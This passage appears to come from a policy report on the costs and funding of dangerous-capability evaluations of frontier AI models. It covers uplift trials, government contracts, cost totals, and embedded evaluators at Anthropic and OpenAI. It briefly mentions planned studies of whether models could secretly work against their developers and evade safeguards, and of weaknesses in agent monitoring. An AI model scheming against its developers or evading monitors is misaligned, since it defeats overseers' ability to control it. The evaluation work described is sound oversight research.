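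The cheaper trials seem to find larger effects. The gain from 5% to 17% is much larger than any the laboratory trial found, although participants in both trials used models from about the same time. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than novices using them. For tasks that a model can do by itself, running the model is cheaper than paying people to use it, and an evaluator can often learn more about the danger that way. Human participants are most useful for testing physical work.

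Small laboratory pilots can still help the organisers of a large trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with two groups of five volunteers, and argues for recording in detail how people use the AI instead of testing for uplift with a single yes-or-no result. The AI confused the volunteers by inventing details about the laboratory equipment. Ten people are too few to measure uplift, but a pilot can show whether the tasks are too hard. The 2025 trial would have benefited from a better estimate of task difficulty.

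### The results arrive after the models have changed

A team of four worked for more than a year to prepare the trial, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. The laboratory sessions ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out six months later, on 18 February 2026.

According to METR's post, four frontier models came out while the trial was running. The organisers added two of them, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35 of the 39 study days, so the result applies to the changing mixture of models that the AI group had. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

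A trial with enough people to detect a doubling would take longer. At 153 people every eight weeks, testing 640 people in the same laboratory would take about 33 weeks, unless the organisers rented more space. Because the trial would run for so long, the first and last participants would also use different models.

The organisers can save some of this time in future because they now have working tasks, approvals to build on and a baseline for how novices perform. METR thinks the main obstacle to faster and more frequent trials is finding good people to run them, especially for operations. Its post does not estimate how much shorter the next trial could be.

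### Should every new model get a trial?

Timing is the main argument against running a trial for every model. According to METR's post, developers usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, which is too short for eight weeks of laboratory work. A developer that can't wait can assume the model has the dangerous ability and add safeguards without a trial.

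If a model stays on the developer's own servers, the trial can also come after the release, because the developer can still tighten the safeguards if the trial finds a large uplift. According to the post, a few months of higher risk is acceptable in such cases if misuse is unlikely, but not if the possible harm is intolerable.

The case for frequent trials is stronger now because benchmarks are less reassuring. When models scored below experts, a developer could argue that they were unlikely to help a novice much. Models now score above experts on most biology benchmarks, so the scores can't rule out danger. The laboratory trial shows that high scores don't prove danger either.

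Trial results can also change how experts judge the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, though it does not separate the effects of the two. Respondents also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. By the formula above, a trial would need only about 32 people per group to detect a fivefold increase from 6.6%.

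As a compromise, METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the benchmarks used in between are still reliable. If AI progress requires constant evidence, the post suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models come out. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million at the 2025 price. With 640 people in each, they would cost roughly $10 million to $16 million.

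The post also says that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. This holds if everyone in the AI group can use all the models, as in 2025, but such a trial can't show which model made the difference. Measuring three models separately would require three AI groups and one control group. With 320 people in each, the trial would have 1,280 participants and cost about $9 million to $16 million. Comparing a new model with its predecessor would require even larger groups, because the difference between two models is probably smaller than the difference between having AI and having none.

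A trial before release is most valuable for a model that the developer plans to let anyone download, because the developer can't withdraw it or add safeguards afterwards. A planning trial could give an early warning, as it did for Amazon's model, but only a laboratory trial would test whether novices could do the physical work. With the 2025 design, the sessions alone would delay the release by at least eight weeks.

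## What does a whole assessment cost, and what do contractors charge?

Few published estimates cover a whole assessment. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimates that a high-quality set of tests before a model's release costs around $235,000. Claudia Wilson, an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, wanted Congress to consider making such tests mandatory, and she used the figure to argue that testing is too cheap to slow innovation. At the prices collected in the earlier sections, that is more than twice the cost of running existing automated tests, less than half the cost of an assessment with expert work and new tasks, and about a tenth of the cost of one that also includes a laboratory trial.

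### The $235,000 estimate

Wilson's total was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. She called this "back-of-the-napkin math", but argued that testing would still be a minor expense even if she was wrong by a significant factor. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US China Arms Race* gives a higher upper limit of less than 0.5% of upfront training costs, or under $955,000 for Gemini.

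Wilson's article names three kinds of test (automated benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials) but doesn't divide the total among them. Two of the three now cost more to do well than they did in November 2024. Automated cyber tests need larger token budgets, which can raise the maximum computing cost about 20-fold. The 2025 laboratory uplift trial cost $1.9 million, eight times Wilson's total. Red-teaming costs have probably changed less, because most of the money goes to specialists' pay.

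One public contract comes close to her number. In January 2024, UK AISI agreed to pay the American organisation FutureHouse £235,084 (roughly $300,000 at the time) for "tool-enabled" biology evaluations, according to the British government's public contracts website, Find a Tender (2024). The contract covered only biology, so the match may be a coincidence.

### What UK AISI pays contractors

Governments have to publish many of their contracts, and those are the best source for what outside work costs. The table lists five that UK AISI awarded, with details from two government sites, Find a Tender and Contracts Finder (2024).

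| What the institute bought | Value | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-enabled biology evaluations | £235,084 | Signed 18 January 2024 | Find a Tender |
| Cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice | £293,151 | 1 February to 25 April 2024 | Contracts Finder |
| Administration of a fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million | 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025 | Contracts Finder |
| Threat models of attacks on AI safeguards | £298,000 to £600,000 | 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | Contracts Finder |
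| Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5 million | Signed 1 July 2025 | Find a Tender |

None of these is the price of assessing one model. The cyber contract of early 2024 comes closest to a price for a fixed period of work. It averaged about £24,400 a week ($31,000 at the time) over 12 weeks, which would pay for four or five technical staff at $7,000 each a week, a rate explained below. The notice doesn't give the number of models or tests, so the contract could have covered one assessment or several.

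The £2.3 million contract is harder to interpret. The institute wanted to "massively increase" the number of evaluations in its suite by buying them from outsiders, and hired a contractor to administer the fund. The total may include money the contractor passed on to the people who built the tests. If so, it is a poor guide to the cost of administration.

The largest contract is worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate of £2.5 million given in Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Eighteen organisations bid, and Rethink Priorities UK won. The institute based 70% of its decision on quality and 20% on price. The notice doesn't give the number of evaluations or an end date, so it can't be used to calculate a cost per assessment.

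The market seems to have grown. In 2024 the government gave FutureHouse its contract without a competition because, for technical reasons, no other supplier could do the work. Eighteen months later 18 suppliers bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized, although the work was different.

Evaluators also buy services that support the tests. UK AISI has a separate contract for recruiting human participants, according to Find a Tender's *AI Security Institute*. It also commissioned an outside review of its risk assessment methods, for which Find a Tender lists offers of about £64,000. The total of the contracts for one subject, such as biology, therefore leaves out some of the cost of testing it.

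### The European tender

The European Commission divided its money by type of risk, so its prices are easier to compare. Its 2025 tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, seeks contractors to help the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The tender is worth €9.08 million (The EU AI Act Newsletter, *AI Office Tender*), and the money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme (Werner 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives amounts for four of the six lots. The last row of the table shows the rest of the €9.08 million.

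| Lot | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyber offence | €2.0 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, and software for running agentic tests (two lots) | €2.28 million |

A contractor for one of the five risk lots has to do much more than test models. The notice asks for:

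- workshops with the AI Office to agree on risk scenarios and thresholds;
- new tests that stay private to the Commission;
- work to fit existing public tests into the same framework;
- a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments;
- complex evaluations on demand, such as red-teaming and uplift studies;
- regular briefings on new models and incidents.

The tender price can't be converted into a price per model, because the scope varies by lot and the notice doesn't specify how many evaluations the Commission can demand. If the AI Office spent the whole €1.8 million lot, it would pay €180,000 per model for ten models or €600,000 per model for three.

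At about $1.17 to the euro, €1.8 million is $2.1 million, only slightly more than the 2025 laboratory trial cost. A contractor who ran one such trial would have about $200,000 left for the workshops, new tests and briefings, so the uplift studies in the tender will probably have to be small pilots or computer-based trials.

Several organisations also share the money. The research organisation FAR.AI leads the winning group. In its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it promises threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio (2026) names SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights among the other members. An equal split of the lot among these five would give each €360,000, about the annual cost of one technical employee in the American estimate below. SecureBio, which will develop the biological tests, had already won a contract for similar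 work from the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### What the evaluator's own staff cost

Most contract notices omit the cost of employees. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated it in 2026 as part of a budget for CAISI. IFP consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI.

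IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and overheads. Over 50 working weeks of 40 hours, that is $7,000 a week or $175 an hour, compared with the $100 an hour that METR advertised for contractors. IFP uses one rate for everybody and acknowledges that it is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. AI companies probably pay more.

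IFP expects staff to account for most of the spending. It sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, and contracts and grants at 10%, which makes computing about 7% of the total. IFP also budgets more for developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million) than for running evaluations and monitoring the field ($13.7 million).

The weakest assumption is that the tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". IFP uses it to argue that staff can move on to other work after building a first set of tests. But models nearly saturated METR's enlarged suite within months. If other suites age as quickly, staff will have to keep building tests, and the saving will not appear.

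### Three totals

The totals below are calculated from the component prices in the earlier sections and IFP's staff cost. They cover one model and assume the evaluator already has working software and secure servers.

For automated tests only, the evaluator runs existing suites. The computing has four parts:

- **Cyber:** 355 capture-the-flag runs and 300 tuning runs at $10 each, plus ten range attempts at $85, come to $7,400.
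- **Autonomy:** 1,000 runs at $10 each, about the size of METR's main test, come to $10,000.
- **AI research:** one pass through PaperBench and one through MLE-bench cost $15,000 at their published prices.
- **Biology:** 1,000 questions, asked ten times with answers of 4,000 tokens each, cost $1,000 at $25 per million output tokens.

Four staff then spend two weeks setting up, repairing and checking the runs, which costs $56,000.

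An assessment with experts and new tasks adds $80,000 for staff and specialists. Two more staff work on elicitation for four weeks ($56,000), and ten specialists red-team the model for three days at $100 an hour ($24,000). The evaluator commissions 30 new tasks that each take a person 40 hours. At the prices given earlier, these tasks cost $1.8 million, or $300,000 per model if they are used for six models. Five runs of each task cost roughly $30,000 in computing.

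The most expensive version adds a laboratory trial at the 2025 price.

| Cost | Automated tests only | With experts and new tasks | With a laboratory trial as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for existing tests | $33,400 | $33,400 | $33,400 |
| Staff to run and check them | $56,000 | $56,000 | $56,000 |
| Elicitation and red-teaming | none | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Share of 30 new tasks | none | $300,000 | $300,000 |
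| Computing for the new tasks | none | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Laboratory trial | none | none | $1,900,000 |
| **Total** | **about $90,000** | **about $500,000** | **about $2.4 million** |
| Largest cost | Staff (63%) | New tasks (60%) | Trial (79%) |

Computing's share of the total cost falls from 37% for automated tests to 13% with experts and new tasks, and to 3% with the trial. IFP's figure for a whole testing centre is 7%, which is within that range.

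The price of the model matters most when the evaluator runs only automated tests. If the model cost five times as much per token, as Claude Mythos Preview did compared with Opus 4.6, and the AI research tests still cost $15,000, computing for the existing tests would rise to $107,000, nearly twice the cost of the staff. The total would rise to $163,000. With experts and new tasks, the total would rise from $500,000 to about $690,000. The trial would still account for most of the cost of the most expensive version, because the participants use few tokens.

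The number of models sharing the one-off costs matters even more. If the new tasks served only one model, the assessment with experts and new tasks would cost $2 million instead of $500,000. METR has proposed periodic trials that cover several models. If four models shared one laboratory trial, the cost of an assessment with a trial would fall from $2.4 million to just under $1 million per model.

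The totals understate the cost for an evaluator who starts with nothing, because they leave out a new cyber range and the work of keeping the model contained, for which no good prices exist. A new biology question set would add $400,000 if it cost as much as the Virology Capabilities Test. Twenty unpublished software flaws would add $1 million to $2 million. These are also one-off costs that could be spread over several models.

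Wilson's figure looks reasonable for an assessment that relies on existing tests. Running the automated tests ($89,400), red-teaming with ten specialists ($24,000) and paying participants in a small computer-based trial (at most $44,000 in Zhang and colleagues' trial) comes to about $157,000. That leaves about $78,000 of her $235,000 for organising the trial and grading the answers. Her figure would not also cover building new tests or any laboratory work.

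In the May 2025 talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier said that evaluating AI capabilities thoroughly costs millions of dollars a year. Testing six models a year at $500,000 each would cost $3 million, which is consistent with his figure. Cottier also gave a reason to spend the money: the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, so an ability that only an expensive test can reveal today will soon be cheap for many people to use. An evaluator who saves money by testing on a small budget loses the chance to find that ability before then.

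### Cost as a share of development spending

Wilson's argument depends on how the cost of testing compares with the cost of developing the model. The table divides the three totals by four training costs. The first three training costs are in her article, and the fourth is the low end of a forecast for GPT-6 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

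| Cost of training the model | Automated tests only | With experts and new tasks | With a laboratory trial as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| $78 million (estimate for GPT-4) | 0.11% | 0.64% | 3.1% |
| $191 million (estimate for Gemini) | 0.05% | 0.26% | 1.3% |
| $1 billion (forecast for 2027) | 0.009% | 0.05% | 0.24% |
| $25 billion (Alexander's forecast for GPT-6) | 0.0004% | 0.002% | 0.01% |

The Center for AI Policy's claim that testing costs no more than 0.5% of the cost of training holds for the largest developers, even if the assessment includes a laboratory trial. It fails for a model as cheap to train as GPT-4 if the evaluator commissions new tasks. The limit holds for automated tests when training costs more than about $18 million, for an assessment with experts and new tasks above $100 million, and for one that includes a laboratory trial above $480 million.

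The training costs are much less certain than they appear here. The two forecasts in the table differ by a factor of 25, and Alexander's range goes up to $75 billion. Wilson notes that her training figures leave out the costs of staff and of running the model for customers. Including those would make testing's share even smaller.

Alexander reached a similar conclusion by guessing the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another non-profit evaluator. He rounded the sum up to $25 million, a thousandth of $25 billion, because companies pay higher salaries. His figure is about ten times the $2.4 million total above, but it covers a year of work by two organisations, which could include testing many models.

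*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes spending 0.05% of an AI company's capital expenditure on outside assessments. The paper estimated this in July 2025 at $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. This would pay for 4 to 20 assessments with a laboratory trial, or 20 to 100 without one. The budget could therefore fund much more testing than the $235,000 estimate implies.

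Testing is also a small expense compared with a large developer's sales. If a company had $10 billion in annual revenue, released ten models a year and ran a separate laboratory trial for each, it would spend $24 million a year on the trials, or 0.24% of revenue.

### Delay, small developers and outside testers

For a large developer, the time that testing takes may cost more than the tests. Alexander estimated that testing would cost a thousandth as much as training. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would be in complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1% instead. Based on his forecast of GPT-6's training costs, that would be $250 million to $750 million.

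A figure of that size is plausible. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, each week of delay postpones about $19 million of revenue. Two weeks of automated tests would postpone $38 million, and an eight-week laboratory trial would postpone $154 million, which is 64 times the $2.4 million cost of the whole assessment. These estimates overstate the loss, because the developer can run tests while it finishes other work, and customers can keep using the old model. But the potential loss explains why a developer might agree to pay for testing and still resist waiting for it. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release.

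For small developers, testing can be expensive relative to training. A company that spends $5 million on training would pay an extra 1.8% for automated tests, 10% for an assessment with experts and new tasks, and 48% if it also ran a laboratory trial. The Center for AI Policy responds that the rules should apply only to the most powerful models, which small companies can't afford to train anyway. This works if the rules define those models by training cost. But a small company that adapts a powerful downloadable model spends little on training and may still end up with a model worth testing.

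Even routine tests can take a lot of computing relative to a small model's training. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the example of Pythia, a research project that released 16 models with 154 checkpoints each (copies saved partway through training). Running a standard set of benchmarks on all 2,464 checkpoints can take more computing than the training did. Dangerous capability assessments rarely test so many versions, but the example shows that the ratio of testing to training for the largest models can be misleading for smaller ones.

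Outside testers have no training budget or model sales to cover the cost. A $500,000 bill is trivial for a developer, but at IFP's rate it equals the cost of more than a year of one technical employee's time. Axios reports that larger security benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build because they use so much computing.

Investigating an incident can cost more than the assessment itself. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in API credits. That is more than four times the total for automated tests above, and enough to read 80 billion tokens at $5 per million. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and providing them probably cost the company less than the list price. An independent tester without free credits would have had to pay the full $400,000 in addition to paying its investigators.

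## Who pays for each part today?

Developers pay for most of the computing, including much of what outside evaluators use. Evaluators pay their staff from donations, taxes, investment or fees, depending on the organisation. Whoever commissions a set of tasks or a trial usually pays for it. For METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credits and METR paid its own staff, which is a typical arrangement.

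The newest arrangement dates from September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has a settled system for funding this work, according to CNBC (2026).

### The ledger

The table shows who pays each cost. It relies on statements by evaluators and developers and on the contracts and trials in the earlier sections. "Probably" means the payer was inferred from who did the work. The table also includes two companies not mentioned earlier: Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, and Accenture, a consulting firm whose staff will work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models.

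| Cost | Developers | Governments | Donors | Investors and customers of commercial evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Their own tests, and free tokens for METR | Runs by UK AISI and CAISI | Probably METR's tests of models whose developers took no part | Probably Irregular's and Vals AI's own runs |
| Staff | Their own test teams, and Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic | The institutes' staff, and part of METR's | Most of METR's | Vals AI's 30 or so employees |
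| Task building | Probably their private tests | UK AISI's private hacking challenges and cyber ranges | METR's tasks and human baselines | Tests made to order, such as the cyber benchmark a client wanted from EquiStamp |
| Trials | Anthropic's small trials, and probably Amazon's planning trial | UK AISI's recruitment of participants | A METR researcher's work on the 2025 laboratory trial | Probably part of Scale AI's computer-based trial with SecureBio |
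| Outside experts | Probably the 67 graders in Amazon's trial | FutureHouse and other contractors | The contractors METR pays to attempt its tasks | Unclear |

The columns overlap, since UK AISI is one of METR's listed funders. British taxpayers therefore support testing through the institute's own staff, its contractors and METR. METR also lists foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems.

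Donations are also hard to trace to a particular cost. According to METR's *Why donate?*, gifts through its recommended donation platform are unrestricted, so METR can spend them on staff, tasks or anything else.

The 2025 laboratory trial also fits more than one column, because staff at several AI developers contributed some of their working time to it.

### How much money each payer has

The published amounts count different things, so the last column matters as much as the second.

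| Source of the money | Amount | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's donors | $13.6 million | 2024 | Contributions in one year |
| METR's donors | about $71 million | Six months to August 2026 | Commitments |
| The Audacious Project, for METR and RAND | about $38 million | October 2024 | A grant, about $17 million of it for METR |
| Vals AI's investors | $40 million | August 2026 | A funding round |
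| Anthropic | at least $1 billion | Five years from September 2026 | Planned investment in evaluators inside the company |
| Accenture | at least $1 billion | Five years from September 2026 | The same |
| UK AISI | £8.1 million to £8.4 million | January 2024 to July 2025 | The five contracts in the previous section, added together |
| IFP's proposal for CAISI | $38.3 million | 2026 | A think tank's estimate for developing and running evaluations |

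METR's *Updates* reports the $71 million in commitments, and CNBC took the $13.6 million in 2024 contributions from METR's most recent tax filing. Donors may pay the commitments over several years, so METR's annual income may not have grown fivefold. If they paid over three years, METR would receive about $24 million a year, 1.7 times its 2024 contributions.

The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED, made a large grant that METR shared with RAND, as METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR works on models that act autonomously, and RAND focuses mainly on misuse. The amounts in the table come from PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, an automated summary of the announcement, so they are less reliable than the others. If they are right, METR's share was larger than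 its total contributions for 2024, so at least $3.4 million of it must have counted towards another year.

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, 50 people would cost $17.5 million a year. $71 million would pay for about four years of that, with nothing left for contractors or new tasks. METR also plans to use the money for work besides testing models, including investigating incidents and evaluating the systems developers use to monitor their agents.

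Vals AI's $40 million from investors is weak evidence that money is available for dangerous capability tests. The company grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, but it mainly measures how well models do professional work. Investors can expect a return because businesses will pay for help choosing which model to buy. Few businesses have that reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help a novice make a virus, so the customers for such tests are mostly AI developers and governments.

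Government spending is the hardest to add up from public documents. UK AISI's contracts come to roughly $11 million over 18 months, which is a minimum for its spending because it excludes staff, servers and any contract not in the table. The CAISI figure is what IFP thinks the centre should have, and the centre may get much less. The EU's €9.08 million tender covers outside contractors but not the AI Office's own employees.

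Governments can also reduce their costs by sending developers to a commercial evaluator. When CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it agreed to develop tests with the data company Scale AI. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* explains that developers of any size can have Scale AI test their models and choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale AI argued that this spares governments from building their own testing infrastructure, which it called costly and slow. The government helps design the tests but doesn't have to run them, so the developer or Scale AI pays for that.

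### Who pays when tokens are free

A developer can choose not to charge an evaluator, or it can grant credits, which cover a set amount of use at list price. Either way, the evaluator pays nothing and the developer pays to run the chips. If the developer has no spare chips, it also loses the sales it could have made with the ones the evaluator uses.

Credits can cost a developer much less than they save an evaluator. If, hypothetically, OpenAI spent 25 cents to process tokens it sells for a dollar, the $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation would have cost it $100,000. The credits still saved METR $400,000, which is more than a technical employee costs for a year at IFP's rate.

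METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as providers of access and tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In an older forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's Beth Barnes wrote that several developers gave METR free access even when it was not evaluating one of their models. The donated tokens probably lower METR's staff costs too, since they can do engineering work it would otherwise pay people to do.

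Developers don't subsidise every test. METR lists 15 reports on the capabilities of particular models, published between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks 12 as partnerships with the developers. The other three covered downloadable Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, whose developers took no part. METR probably paid for the computing in those three from donations.

METR could easily afford to buy the tokens for its routine tests. Testing 15 models with 1,000 runs each would cost $150,000 at the $10,000 per 1,000 runs estimated earlier, or about 0.2% of the $71 million. Long tasks and investigations cost much more, but even the $400,000 in credits is less than 0.6% of that sum.

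Access to unreleased models is harder to replace, because developers do not sell it. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that working with unreleased models and not having to pay for all its computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Buying its own tokens would remove only the second incentive.

Free access also lets the developer decide how much computing the evaluator gets. A low usage cap could make the model look less capable than it is.

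The evaluator has to pay for protecting the access it receives. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which are codes that let software use a model through a paid account. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. A stolen key for an unreleased model would be much more serious, so an evaluator with deeper access has to spend more on security.

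### Why METR took no payment from OpenAI

METR had a rule against fees before the Hugging Face incident. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, including its reviews of developers' own assessments and its tests of new models. It says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps make the results accurate.

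METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language reprint of its summary, reports that two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working for METR as a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment for the work, "per our standard policy".

Three people working on site for six days comes to at most 144 hours, or about $25,000 at IFP's $175 an hour. The credits were worth 16 times as much at list price. The three people must have spent more time analysing the records and writing the report, so the full staff cost was higher. But OpenAI probably covered most of the cost of an investigation into its own agents, even though it paid METR nothing. It also contributed its employees' time and internal records.

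A fee would give METR a reason to want the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true independence has to be financial. An auditor that publishes an unfavourable report may wonder whether its business will "dry up". METR's rule protects it from losing fees, but OpenAI could still refuse it access after an unfavourable report.

Donations can raise similar questions. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It now refuses donations from all employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes described an earlier policy that allowed gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers,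 as long as those gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

Refusing that money makes hiring harder. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, especially because AI companies were offering rapidly rising pay. Developers therefore raise an evaluator's staff costs by competing for the same people, even when they pay none of those costs.

### Paying evaluators who work inside the company

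An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's, and can observe a model during training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

Anthropic chose Accenture six days later. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming, testing safeguards and checking whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent.

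CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that each company has committed at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. The Straits Times reports only that each company expects to invest that much. The sum is not the price of a set number of assessments.

If Anthropic spent its $1 billion evenly, it would pay $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in commitments in its best-funded six months. That would employ about 570 people at IFP's rate, or pay for 83 assessments with a laboratory trial at the $2.4 million each estimated in the previous section. However, much of the money will go to other kinds of safety work.

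Accenture, the evaluator, is also paying for part of the work, with $1 billion of its own. It can try to earn the money back from other customers, since the deal lets it work with other developers. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in more evaluators and that the details of embedded evaluation are "still being worked out".

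In September, Anthropic and METR, one of the evaluators it had approached, were discussing a pilot of some parts of embedded evaluation. METR would fund the pilot itself. It had already begun its 11-week study of AI research at Anthropic, also without a fee. Anthropic would pay one outside evaluator directly, and donors would pay for another.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter about these arrangements on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. They asked that evaluators have no owners or governors from frontier AI companies, no other significant business with those companies, and no payment that depends on the findings. A developer could still pay an evaluator a fixed fee under these terms.

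Accenture may have trouble meeting the condition on other business. It already works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies, according to NPR. An unfavourable evaluation could therefore put more than the evaluation fee at risk for Accenture. The press releases about the evaluation deal didn't address this possible conflict.

OpenAI took longer. In October, according to CNBC, it said in a post that it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors". On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks:

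- **Apollo Research** will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training to help with debugging and with making them behave as intended.
- **METR** will run two assessments, on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and on monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward.
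- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

OpenAI will provide access to internal models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, along with discussions with its researchers and engineers. This will use OpenAI's staff time and computing, whether or not it also pays a fee. Under METR's rule, its donors will pay for its staff. The other three organisations can make different arrangements. Goodfire's work is most like an ordinary service for a customer, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

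METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks on an earlier, small assessment of this kind, looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. At $7,000 a week each, their time would cost $42,000. Four projects of that size would cost $168,000 in staff time, far less than Anthropic plans to spend with Accenture. OpenAI's projects will probably last longer, and the company says they are only the first phase.

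The two programmes may differ in access as well as money. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's version falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme does not provide employee-level access, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators. Narrower access costs a developer less because fewer employees have to answer questions and prepare systems for outsiders.

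### What the White House accord and new laws change

On 29 September 2026, President Trump presented a one-page accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which suggests that each will pay its own auditor. CNBC reported in October that the funding of outside evaluators remained an open question.

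OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. It can count METR's unpaid work towards those commitments, so a company may partly meet them with an assessment that donors paid for.

Some lawmakers want governments to license evaluators. In June 2025, Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed that governments authorise "independent verification organizations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Two members of the US Congress included the idea in a bill they introduced in July 2026. California's governor has signed two related bills, one setting up a framework for such organisations and the other a register of AI auditors.

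A licence alone doesn't fund an evaluator. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". His concern assumes that developers will pay the evaluators. A licensed evaluator would risk its licence if it approved a model too easily, but the developer could still take its business to a more lenient licensed competitor.

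Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the evaluators, so that no developer could reward or punish them by giving or withholding a contract. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators who worked with one company would have to rotate after a set period. Evaluators would still depend on developers for access, and the Frontier Model Forum, which they want to start the fund, is the industry's own body.

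The July 2025 plan described philanthropy as too unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR's $71 million shows that one well-known evaluator can now raise a lot from donors, but lesser-known ones may not be able to. If each of the accord's six signatories paid the $10 million to $50 million that the plan suggests for a top company, the fund would have $60 million to $300 million a year. The upper end would exceed the $200 million a year that Anthropic plans for the Accenture partnership, and the fund could divide its money among many evaluators.

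## Can evaluators keep up with the pace of releases?

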